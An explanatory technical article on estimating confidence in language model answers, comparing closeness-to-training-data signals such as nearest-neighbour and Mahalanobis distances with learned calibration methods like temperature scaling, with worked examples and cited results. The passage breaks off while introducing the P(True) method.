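# Confidence in language model outputs: closeness to training data versus learned calibration

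## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A language model learns from a very large collection of text to predict what text comes next, and can use what it learns to answer questions. Some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as fluently as the right ones. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a court ruling has to decide whether to act on the answer or check it first, often without knowing enough to decide easily. A confidence score is meant to help with this decision. It is a number attached to the answer, and it should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Software can also use the score, for example to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer.

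Researchers compute confidence scores in many ways. Some methods measure how closely a question or answer resembles the model's training text. Others fit a score to a record of the model's right and wrong answers.

A good confidence score would be useful because current models often guess when they lack a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, described their test of factual recall in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Each model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that declining is better than being wrong. The current version has 3,000 open-ended questions and allows no tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Three weeks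 earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right, including those it declined, rather than among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its rate of 11% means that it was wrong on about 5% of the whole test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of all questions. That is a little over half of the 21% it did not get right, a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Carbon's.

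### Calibration and discrimination

A model that either answers or declines is in effect giving a confidence score with only two values. A finer score is more useful, provided that its numbers mean something. A score is calibrated if, of the answers given confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. In their example, a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

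Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score can be calibrated without doing this. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 700 are right. Score A is 0.70 for every answer. Score B is 0.95 for 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.325 for the other 400, of which 130 are right. Both scores are calibrated, since 700/1,000 is 0.70, 570/600 is 0.95 and 130/400 is 0.325. But only score B helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because score A is the same for every answer.

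The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group the answers into M bins by score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the fraction of answers that are right, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

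Here N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the fraction of those that are right and conf is their average score. Scores A and B both have an ECE of zero, which illustrates the measure's main weakness. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, anyone can push ECE towards zero by giving every answer a score equal to the overall accuracy on the dataset. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify.

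The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

For score A, the 700 right answers each contribute 0.3² and the 300 wrong ones 0.7², which averages to 0.21. For score B, the average is about 0.116. B's lower average is better because the Brier score depends on both how well calibrated a confidence score is and how much it differs between right and wrong answers.

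The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Every pair ties under score A, so its AUROC is 0.5. Under score B, the right answer scores higher in about 73% of pairs and ties in another 25%, so its AUROC is about 0.86.

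Unlike ECE, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect miscalibration. Suppose score C is score B with every number cut in half. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the numbers are now far too low. C's Brier score is worse than that of A, which carries no information about individual answers.

| Score | Values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 for all 1,000 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
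| B | 0.95 for 600, 0.325 for 400 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.475 for 600, 0.1625 for 400 | 0.35 | 0.262 | 0.86 |

People often use a score for selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the score passes a threshold and otherwise declines or escalates the question to a person or a stronger system. With score B and a threshold of 0.9, the system answers 600 questions and gets 30 wrong, so the error rate drops from 30% to 5%. It leaves 400 questions unanswered, including 130 that the model would have got right. Score A does not allow selective prediction, because any threshold lets through either every question or none.

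Score C could sort answers the same way as B, but only for someone who knew to set the threshold at, say, 0.4. Finding that threshold requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. With a calibrated score, the user can work out the threshold from the stakes alone. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile whenever the score is above 0.9.

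In real models too, one score can be better calibrated while another discriminates better. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but 65% of its answers were correct. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. A score based on the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer did much better, with an ECE of 0.104 and an AUROC of 0.838. Combining that probability with a check on whether repeated answers agreed improved the ECE to 0.081 but lowered the AUROC to 0.786. Which of these last two scores is better depends on whether the user needs trustworthy numbers or a good ranking.

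One small model is weak evidence for a general rule, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam. Well-calibrated models did not reliably give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and high accuracy did not guarantee either ability.

Studies disagree about how calibration is affected by post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and suit its users. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense hold that post-training damages calibration, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Tao and colleagues compared versions of the open model Qwen3 before and after post-training and found that both calibration and ranking improved. These findings come from different models and different tests, so both may be correct. Calibration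 is a property of a particular score on a particular set of questions, so saying only that a model "is well calibrated" leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Developers seldom say even that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What "training data" can mean

Arguments about confidence often depend on whether a question is close to "the training data", a phrase with at least three meanings. It can mean the pretraining corpus, the very large text collection from which the model first learned. It can mean a fine-tuning or task set, a much smaller collection of examples that developers use to adapt the model to one job or to represent that job. It can also mean the labelled data used to fit the confidence score, which consists of answers that someone marked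 right or wrong.

Suppose a hospital adapts a general model to its own discharge notes, then fits a confidence score to 2,000 graded answers about heart disease. A doctor asks the model about malaria. The pretraining corpus almost certainly contains a great deal about malaria, but the discharge notes may contain almost nothing and the graded answers contain nothing. So the model may well answer correctly, but the score hasn't been tested on questions of this type. Whether the question is "close to the training data" depends on which of these three datasets is meant.

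Many disagreements in this area come from mixing these meanings. For example, a researcher may show that closeness predicts correct answers on a narrow classification task, where the reference set (the examples to which closeness is measured) is a few thousand task examples. A critic may reply that closeness is not very informative because a modern model has read about nearly everything, but that objection concerns the pretraining corpus and doesn't bear on the result. Similarly, a warning that a learned score fails "far from its training data" is normally about the graded answers, and the pretraining corpus has no direct bearing on it. Anyone who relies on a learned score therefore has to ask how close the new question is to the graded ones, so the two families of methods are not fully separate.

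### Uncertainty, shift and consistency

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data could reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data themselves and would remain. A model has epistemic uncertainty about the date of an obscure treaty if that date was never in its training data. The question "How long is the bridge?", with no bridge named, produces aleatoric uncertainty however much training data the model has had. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking up information or training further when uncertainty is epistemic and abstaining when it is aleatoric, though for the bridge it would seem more natural to ask which one the user means. ECE and the Brier score do not separate the two kinds. Distance-based scores are meant mainly to measure epistemic uncertainty, and *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large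 Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) lists distances between a model's internal representations among the ways to estimate it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a score is used on and those it was fitted on. Suppose the questions in the worked example get harder, so that only 300 in 1,000 fall in the 0.95 group and 700 fall in the 0.325 group. Overall accuracy drops to about 51%. Score A stays at 0.70, so it is badly overconfident. Score B stays calibrated as long as the model is still right 95% of the time in the first group and 32.5% of the time in the second. If those rates also change, because the new questions differ in a way the score does not reflect, score B becomes miscalibrated too, and nobody can detect this from the scores alone.

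Output consistency is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If eight answers out of ten agree, the consistency is 0.8, but this does not mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right. For free-text answers, Hobelsberger and colleagues sampled several responses and averaged how similar each pair was in meaning. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no answers already marked as right or wrong, but it requires asking each question several times, and a model that repeats the same mistake will look confident. Users also cannot assume that a model will be consistent. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks and reports several failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer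 altogether. Even on easy questions, the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models are right every time, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

### The competing approaches

The first approach uses a similarity signal, a score computed from how close an input or output is to a set of training examples. Its supporters reason that a model has more relevant training to draw on when a question resembles those examples, so answers to unusual questions deserve less trust. Computing the signal requires no record of past mistakes, and it can flag a question unlike any of the examples. However, closeness is only a proxy for correctness, and a distance cannot be read directly as the probability that an answer is correct.

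The second approach, learned calibration, fits a confidence score to answers labelled right or wrong so that the score matches observed accuracy. It directly estimates how likely an answer is to be right, which is what the user wants to know. The score can use any helpful signal, including the model's own probabilities and the consistency of its outputs. However, this approach needs labelled answers, and its scores are less reliable the more later questions differ from the labelled examples.

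A third view is that closeness and learned calibration should be combined. Closeness can be one input to a learned score, with its weight learned from the labelled answers. It can also serve as a separate check that flags questions too far from the labelled examples for the learned score to be trusted.

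## Confidence from closeness to training data

### The case for measuring closeness

People who favour similarity to training data as a confidence signal argue that a model's outputs should be trusted only when the model has been trained on similar examples, and that its output probability does not indicate whether it has.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, gave this argument a mathematical form for classifiers, which are models that choose among K labels. They assumed that the training data carry no information about the right labels outside the training domain, and looked for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. For the Brier score and a broad family of related measures, the solution is

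$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\,P(x \in \text{domain}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(x \notin \text{domain})$$

The formula uses the model's own prediction inside the domain and gives every label the same probability outside it. Suppose a classifier with four labels is 98% sure of one of them, but there is only a 50% chance that the input belongs to its domain. The best confidence is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.62. Because the formula requires an estimate of whether the input is in the domain, Liu and colleagues conclude that good confidence requires "distance awareness", meaning that uncertainty should rise with the distance between the input and the training data.

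An ordinary classifier computes confidence from how far an input lies from its decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, rather than from how close the input is to the training data. An input far from every boundary therefore gets high confidence even if it is also far from every training example. For example, a chatbot trained only to sort weather questions could assign a question about mortgages to one of its weather categories with high confidence.

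Similar failures occur in generated text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN. A common output was "All images are copyrighted". The model's perplexity, which is low when it assigns high probability to its own output, was lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles, so the model was more confident on the less familiar source.

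*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that counts from a model's pretraining corpus are more objective evidence than the model's confidence, because its factual knowledge comes from that corpus. In the paper's example, a detector based on a model's internal signals found little uncertainty in the wrong name for a film's director, but a lot in "II", which the model had copied from the question.

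The worst-case argument is deliberately cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the world as an adversary, and that a less even prediction makes sense when a new input is related to familiar ones, as a pickup truck is to a truck. Language models often handle new combinations of familiar material, so how fast their accuracy falls with distance from the training data has to be measured. The argument also doesn't help with errors inside the domain, where it uses the model's own prediction.

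### Nearest neighbours and density

Measuring closeness requires turning texts into vectors, called embeddings, so that similar texts lie near each other. Developers can produce embeddings with a separate model, or they can use the language model's hidden states, which are the vectors of internal activations it computes at a given layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

The simplest signal is the distance to the nearest reference examples. *Draining Fictitious Knots* uses only the closest one, while Liu and colleagues define distance as an average over the training domain. If a reference set has 990 questions about heart disease and 10 about malaria, a new malaria question may be very close to its nearest neighbour but far from the set on average.

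 *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) also allows for distances that follow the surface on which the data lie, instead of a straight line.

A common version uses the k-th nearest neighbour, so that one stray example can't make an input look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applied it to images, but the steps are the same for text:

1. Embed every reference example and scale each vector to length 1.
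2. Embed the new input in the same way, giving the vector z*.
3. Compute its distance to every reference vector, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest.

$$s_k(x) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so either measure ranks the neighbours identically. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors:

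$$\text{sim}(q, q') = \frac{\phi(q) \cdot \phi(q')}{\lVert \phi(q) \rVert\,\lVert \phi(q') \rVert}$$

where φ(q) is the embedding of question q. To set a threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the k-th neighbour distance for each reference example and sorts the results. With 1,000 examples and a 5% tolerance for false alarms, the threshold is the 950th distance. The 5% is a rate of false alarms about familiarity and implies nothing about the rate of wrong answers.

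The reference set can be any collection that someone can embed. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use a company's own evaluation questions and pass the similarities and the neighbours' past correctness to a trained classifier. They describe the extra computation per question as negligible compared with generating an answer. Storage and search time grow with the reference set, however, because the method stores every vector and searches through them all.

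Kernel density estimation counts how crowded the whole neighbourhood is. It places a small bump around each reference example and averages the heights of the bumps at the new point:

$$\text{KDE}(x_q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x_i, x_q)$$

The kernel K sets the shape of the bump and the bandwidth h sets its width. A common kernel, leaving out a constant, is exp(−distance²/2h²). With h = 1 and three reference examples, the density is about 0.41 if the examples lie at distances 1, 1 and 3 from a question, and about 0.21 if they lie at 1, 3 and 3. The closest example is equally near in both cases, so a score based on it alone would be the same. With a very small bandwidth only the closest examples matter, and with a very large one every question gets nearly the same density.

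*LMD3* (2024) uses a language model's training corpus as the reference set. The exact sum has one term for every training example, which requires too much computation for a realistic corpus, so the method approximates it from nearest neighbours.

### Mahalanobis distance and its variants

Instead of storing every reference example, a developer can summarise them with one bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. This takes only a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new embedding h lies from the mean, relative to that variation:

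$$\text{MD}(h) = (h - \mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu)$$

Some papers take the square root of this score, which does not change the ranking. Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated dimensions with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but the first has a score of 2²/4 = 1 and the second has a score of 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is much more unusual because it is four standard deviations from the mean in its direction, while the first is only one, a distance at which reference examples often lie.

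To apply this to summaries, Ren and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning set. For each article, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over all tokens, then fitted a Gaussian to the averages. They fitted another to the human-written summaries so they could score both inputs and outputs. Scoring then takes little compute. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs a covariance matrix of about 17 million entries, however large the reference set was. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) rates the compute and memory requirements of this family of methods as low, but notes that it needs training data.

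A single Gaussian can be a poor summary of the reference examples. If half of them lie near −5 and the other half near 5, their mean is 0, and an input at 0 gets a perfect score even though it resembles none of them. *Rainproof* (2022) identifies this as the main drawback for text generation, where embeddings form several clusters. In classification, developers can fit one Gaussian per label, but generated text has no labels. The inverse covariance matrix can also be unstable when the embeddings hardly vary in some directions. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) addresses this by first reducing the embeddings to the directions that together explain at least 95% of their variance.

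Relative Mahalanobis distance addresses another problem, which is that some directions vary widely in all text and reveal little about a particular domain. Ren and colleagues adapted it to text generation by subtracting the distance to a broad background corpus:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \text{MD}(h;\,\mu,\Sigma) - \text{MD}(h;\,\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

Suppose the background in the example above also has a mean of zero, with variances of 4 and 16. The point (2, 0) has a background distance of 1, so its relative score is 1 − 1 = 0, meaning it is equally typical of the domain and of general text. The point (0, 2) has a background distance of 2²/16 = 0.25, so its relative score is 16 − 0.25 = 15.75. It is ordinary for general text but very unusual for the domain. The method needs a background reference set as well as one from the domain. For the background, Ren and colleagues used C4, a large collection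 of English web pages, for summaries and the web-based ParaCrawl collection for translation.

The subtraction helped most where the shift was subtle. The input score's AUROC for telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones rose from 0.651 to 0.828, compared with 0.424 for perplexity. These figures measure how well a score separates familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, not good outputs from bad ones. On BBC articles alone, the output score had a rank correlation of 0.053 with human quality ratings, against 0.256 for perplexity. With unfamiliar sources mixed in, the output score had the higher correlation, at 0.385 against 0.300. In this experiment, distance helped detect a change of domain but barely helped rank summaries within one.

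The relative input score was poor at identifying legal text as outside the translation model's training data, with an AUROC of 0.389. But legal text shared many words with those data, and the model translated it well. Its low distance was therefore a good indicator of translation quality, even though the text came from a different source.

Robust density estimation deals with stray examples in the reference set. Take nine values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and add a tenth value of 10. The mean rises to 1 and the variance to 9.9. A new value of 4 would have scored 16 before, but now scores only 0.9. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), which aimed to catch deliberately altered inputs, reduces this distortion in two steps. It first compresses the embeddings with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that explain most of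 the variation. It then looks for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which roughly means the most compact group. The score is the Mahalanobis distance computed from that group:

$$\text{RDE}(h) = (z - \mu_R)^T\,\Sigma_R^{-1}\,(z - \mu_R)$$

where z is the compressed embedding. The reference set is again the task's training set. Fitting takes more work than for the plain version, because of the compression and the search for a compact group, but scoring a new input remains cheap.

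### Counting phrases in the corpus

Developers can also measure closeness without embeddings, by counting how often words and phrases occur in the pretraining corpus. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) takes each question's n-grams of length 1 to 5, looks up their counts in the RedPajama corpus and averages them. It also turns counts into the probability that one token follows the tokens before it:

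$$P(z_n \mid z_1 \ldots z_{n-1}) = \frac{\text{Count}(z_1 \ldots z_n)}{\text{Count}(z_1 \ldots z_{n-1})}$$

If a four-word phrase occurs 200 times and a given fifth word follows it in 50 of those cases, the probability is 0.25.

Min and colleagues count named entities instead. Before the model answers, their system looks up how often the people, places and works in the question occur in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches for supporting documents. After each sentence, it extracts the claimed relations and counts the passages in which both entities appear:

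$$\text{cooc}(h, t) = |\{\omega \in \mathcal{P} : h \in \omega \text{ and } t \in \omega\}|$$

Here h and t are the two entities, and ω is a window of text from the corpus P, 1,000 tokens long in the experiments. A count of zero for any claim triggers a search and a rewrite. A film and a director who never appear together are probably a bad match, but a positive count proves little, since a passage might mention the director only as a guest at the premiere.

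The system was tested with the open OLMo-2 models, whose training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens is public. On two question-answering tests, its exact-match accuracy was 5.3 to 12.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. The competing systems also searched differently, so the counts may not explain the whole gain. A lookup takes milliseconds, and the index needs mainly CPU time and disk space rather than GPUs. The greater obstacle is that many developers keep their corpora secret.

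### Scoring generated text token by token

Mahalanobis distance had worked well for text classification, but it did poorly on whole answers from large language models. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested it on the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality improves as the least confident answers are removed. A PRR of 1 means that confidence ranks the answers perfectly by quality, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse. The plain, relative and robust versions of the distance mostly had a PRR near or below zero. They were informative only on grade-school mathematics, and even there they did no better than using the probability of the answer as the confidence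 score.

One likely reason is that the usual method averages the hidden states of all tokens before it measures distance, which can hide the few tokens that matter. Suppose a two-token answer has hidden states of 3 and −3, in one dimension with mean 0 and variance 1. The average is 0, so the answer looks typical even though each token has a squared distance of 9 from the mean.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, suggest another reason: a false answer comes from the same model as a true one, so its hidden states need not be unusual. They compared 46 scores on 12 combinations of task and model. Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. The three models were small and fairly old, but the result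 agrees with what Vazhentsev and colleagues found on newer ones.

Vazhentsev and colleagues changed both the order of the calculation and the reference set. The pretraining corpus was too large and usually unavailable, and a model may perform badly on parts of it anyway. They therefore had the model answer a set of training questions and kept the tokens only from answers that were good enough. For short answers this meant an exact match with the reference answer. For most other tasks they used a threshold on an automatic measure of factual agreement. They fitted a separate Gaussian at each layer l, measured the distance for each token t in a new answer of T tokens, and only then averaged:

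$$U_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} (h_l(t_i) - \mu_l)^T\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(h_l(t_i) - \mu_l)$$

A relative version subtracts the distance to background text, as before. Measuring each token separately improved the results on every dataset except SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, where all the versions performed similarly. The middle layers usually worked best, which matches earlier research on where models represent the truth of a statement. For Gemma, though, the last layer was better on two datasets. Selecting good answers raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two question-answering datasets.

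Because the best layer varied by task, the researchers used supervised learning to combine the scores from all the model's layers. They compressed the scores into 10 components and fitted a linear regression to predict answer quality from them. They used one part of the training set to fit the Gaussians and another to fit the regression. One version adds the probability of the whole answer as an input. A hybrid version ranks familiar answers by probability alone and unfamiliar ones by a weighted mix of probability and distance.

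The method is partly learned, because quality labels determine which tokens enter the reference set, how much weight each component gets and how the hybrid combines its two signals. Good results for the full method are evidence that distances are useful inputs to a learned score, but weaker evidence that closeness alone is a useful measure of confidence.

The PRR figures for Llama show how much each part contributes. The second column already includes the regression, whose only inputs are relative distances.

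| Task | Probability alone | Learned distance score | Learned score with probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum, word overlap) | −0.343 | 0.389 | 0.372 | 0.395 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
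| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

Distances helped greatly with news summaries and mathematics. On trivia, nearly all of the performance came from probability. On the exam, combining the two worked far better than using either alone. Across all 11 datasets, the learned score with probability had the best average rank of 14 methods, at 2.94, and the hybrid came second at 3.44. The next best, at 5.50, was a probe, a small classifier trained directly on hidden states. The order was the same on Gemma. In one failure, on another news dataset judged by factual agreement, the learned score with probability had a PRR of 0.016 on Llama, against 0.242 for perplexity.

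In a separate test on single claims within longer answers, with Mistral 7B, the learned distance score had an AUROC of 0.647. A score based on the probabilities of alternative wordings reached 0.716, and a hybrid of the two reached 0.750.

The method added 5.3% to 7.6% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added 315% to 700%. Training it on 200 to 500 labeled examples usually worked almost as well as training it on thousands. But performance fell when the researchers trained the method on other datasets and tested it on a new one. On TruthfulQA, the PRR of the learned score with probability dropped from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of probability alone. The hybrid declined less and still had the best average rank. PRR measures only ranking, so these tests don't establish that the scores are calibrated. They also don't establish that the method works on much larger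 models, because all the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) extends the idea by measuring two distances for each token, one to features from correct predictions and one to features from incorrect ones. A trained calibrator then combines these distances with the model's original confidence. The method needs labels because the second distance can't be computed without a record of errors.

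### What counts as close

These scores all depend on how the developer represents the text. A question in unusual wording may look unfamiliar by phrase counts even if the corpus covers its subject thoroughly. Embeddings can place the question close to text that words the same idea differently, but they may also place "the dose for adults" and "the dose for infants" close together, although a model could give the correct dose for one and not the other.

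Hidden states bring a further risk because the model learned them for its own task. A network may map quite different inputs to almost the same point, a problem known as feature collapse. No distance computed at that layer can then tell them apart. Liu and colleagues express the property that prevents this as

$$L_1\,d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\,d(x, x')$$

where d is a meaningful distance between the inputs, h gives the hidden state, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound stops different inputs from merging, and the upper bound stops trivial changes from moving an input far away. Their method limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance. This requires changing how the model is built and trained, so someone who only has access to a finished model cannot use it.

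Confidence also depends on which text is compared with the training data. Distance computed from the answer can, at least in principle, separate a right answer from a wrong one, whereas distance computed from the question alone gives every possible answer the same score. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, output distances were better than input distances at detecting unfamiliar source texts in summarization, but input distances were better in translation. They suggest that output distances work well for summarization because bad summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from the human-written ones in the reference set.

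There is no general rule for choosing the best embedding, layer or segment, so developers usually choose by trial and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, for example, searches for the best layer and number of neighbours separately for each model and dataset, judging the options partly by predictive accuracy. This search requires labelled examples, even when the distance formula uses none.

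## Confidence learned from past right and wrong answers

### The case for fitting correctness directly

Closeness to training data is only a proxy for the probability that an answer is correct, and even the distance scores that did best in tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues relied on graded answers. Supporters of learned calibration would fit a confidence score directly to the grades instead of using closeness.

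This approach doesn't require a theory of why models make mistakes. How unusual a question is needs to affect the confidence scores only if the graded answers show more errors on unusual questions. Developers can also hold back some graded answers and compare the scores with the observed accuracy on them.

For the fit to work, the penalty on the score must be lowest when the score equals the true probability. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the score is c. If the answer is right, the penalty is (1 − c)², and if it is wrong, the penalty is c². The expected penalty is therefore

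$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p - 2pc + c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p, so the expected penalty is lowest only at c = p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a score of 0.7, 0.25 for a score of 0.9 and 0.30 for a score of 1. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not lowest when the confidence score matches the probability of being correct. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model gives it a score of c, the expected absolute difference between score and outcome is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.7, this is 0.42 for an accurate score of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a score of 1, so the penalty encourages overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers alone does not depend on confidence,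 so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalized no more than one given with 51%.

Optimizing a confidence score with a proper scoring rule can only make it as good as the information it uses allows. A score that depends only on a question's topic can at best match the model's average accuracy on each topic. The methods below use different information, and some change the model itself.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

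The simplest methods leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, a model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a positive number τ, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

With logits of 4 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the first option has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2 and 0 and the probability drops to 0.881. The answer stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

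Developers choose the temperature that gives the correct answers in a calibration set the highest overall likelihood. If every question in the set had logits of 4 and 0 and the model got 88.1% of the questions right, the fitted temperature would be 2. The temperature setting that makes generated text more or less varied uses the same formula, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that people usually adjust that setting by hand rather than fit it to labelled data.

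Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and an offset b, and can convert any score s into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

When there are two options and s is the gap between their logits, temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/τ and b = 0.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested temperature scaling on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with a separate temperature for each of its 57 subjects. This reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.237 to 0.097 for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and from 0.129 to 0.084 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. These reductions are large for a method that fits one number per subject from a small labelled set.

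Temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applied a range of temperatures to yes-or-no judgments about cause and effect. Higher temperatures improved the ECE of an overconfident Gemma model, but AUROC hardly changed.

Temperature scaling also gives two inputs with the same logits the same confidence, however far either lies from the training data. Suppose all the questions in a calibration set have logits of 4 and 0, and the model gets 95% of the familiar half right and 60% of the unfamiliar half. The best temperature is about 3.2, which gives every question a confidence of 0.775. This is calibrated for the whole set, but too low for the familiar questions and too high for the unfamiliar ones. The temperature also depends on the mix of questions, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*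 (2026) describes fitted temperatures as generalising poorly from one dataset to another.

### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Answer probabilities are less useful for free text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and split the probability among them. One alternative is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence score. This method, known as P(True), comes from work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes it from the logits ℓ for the next word:

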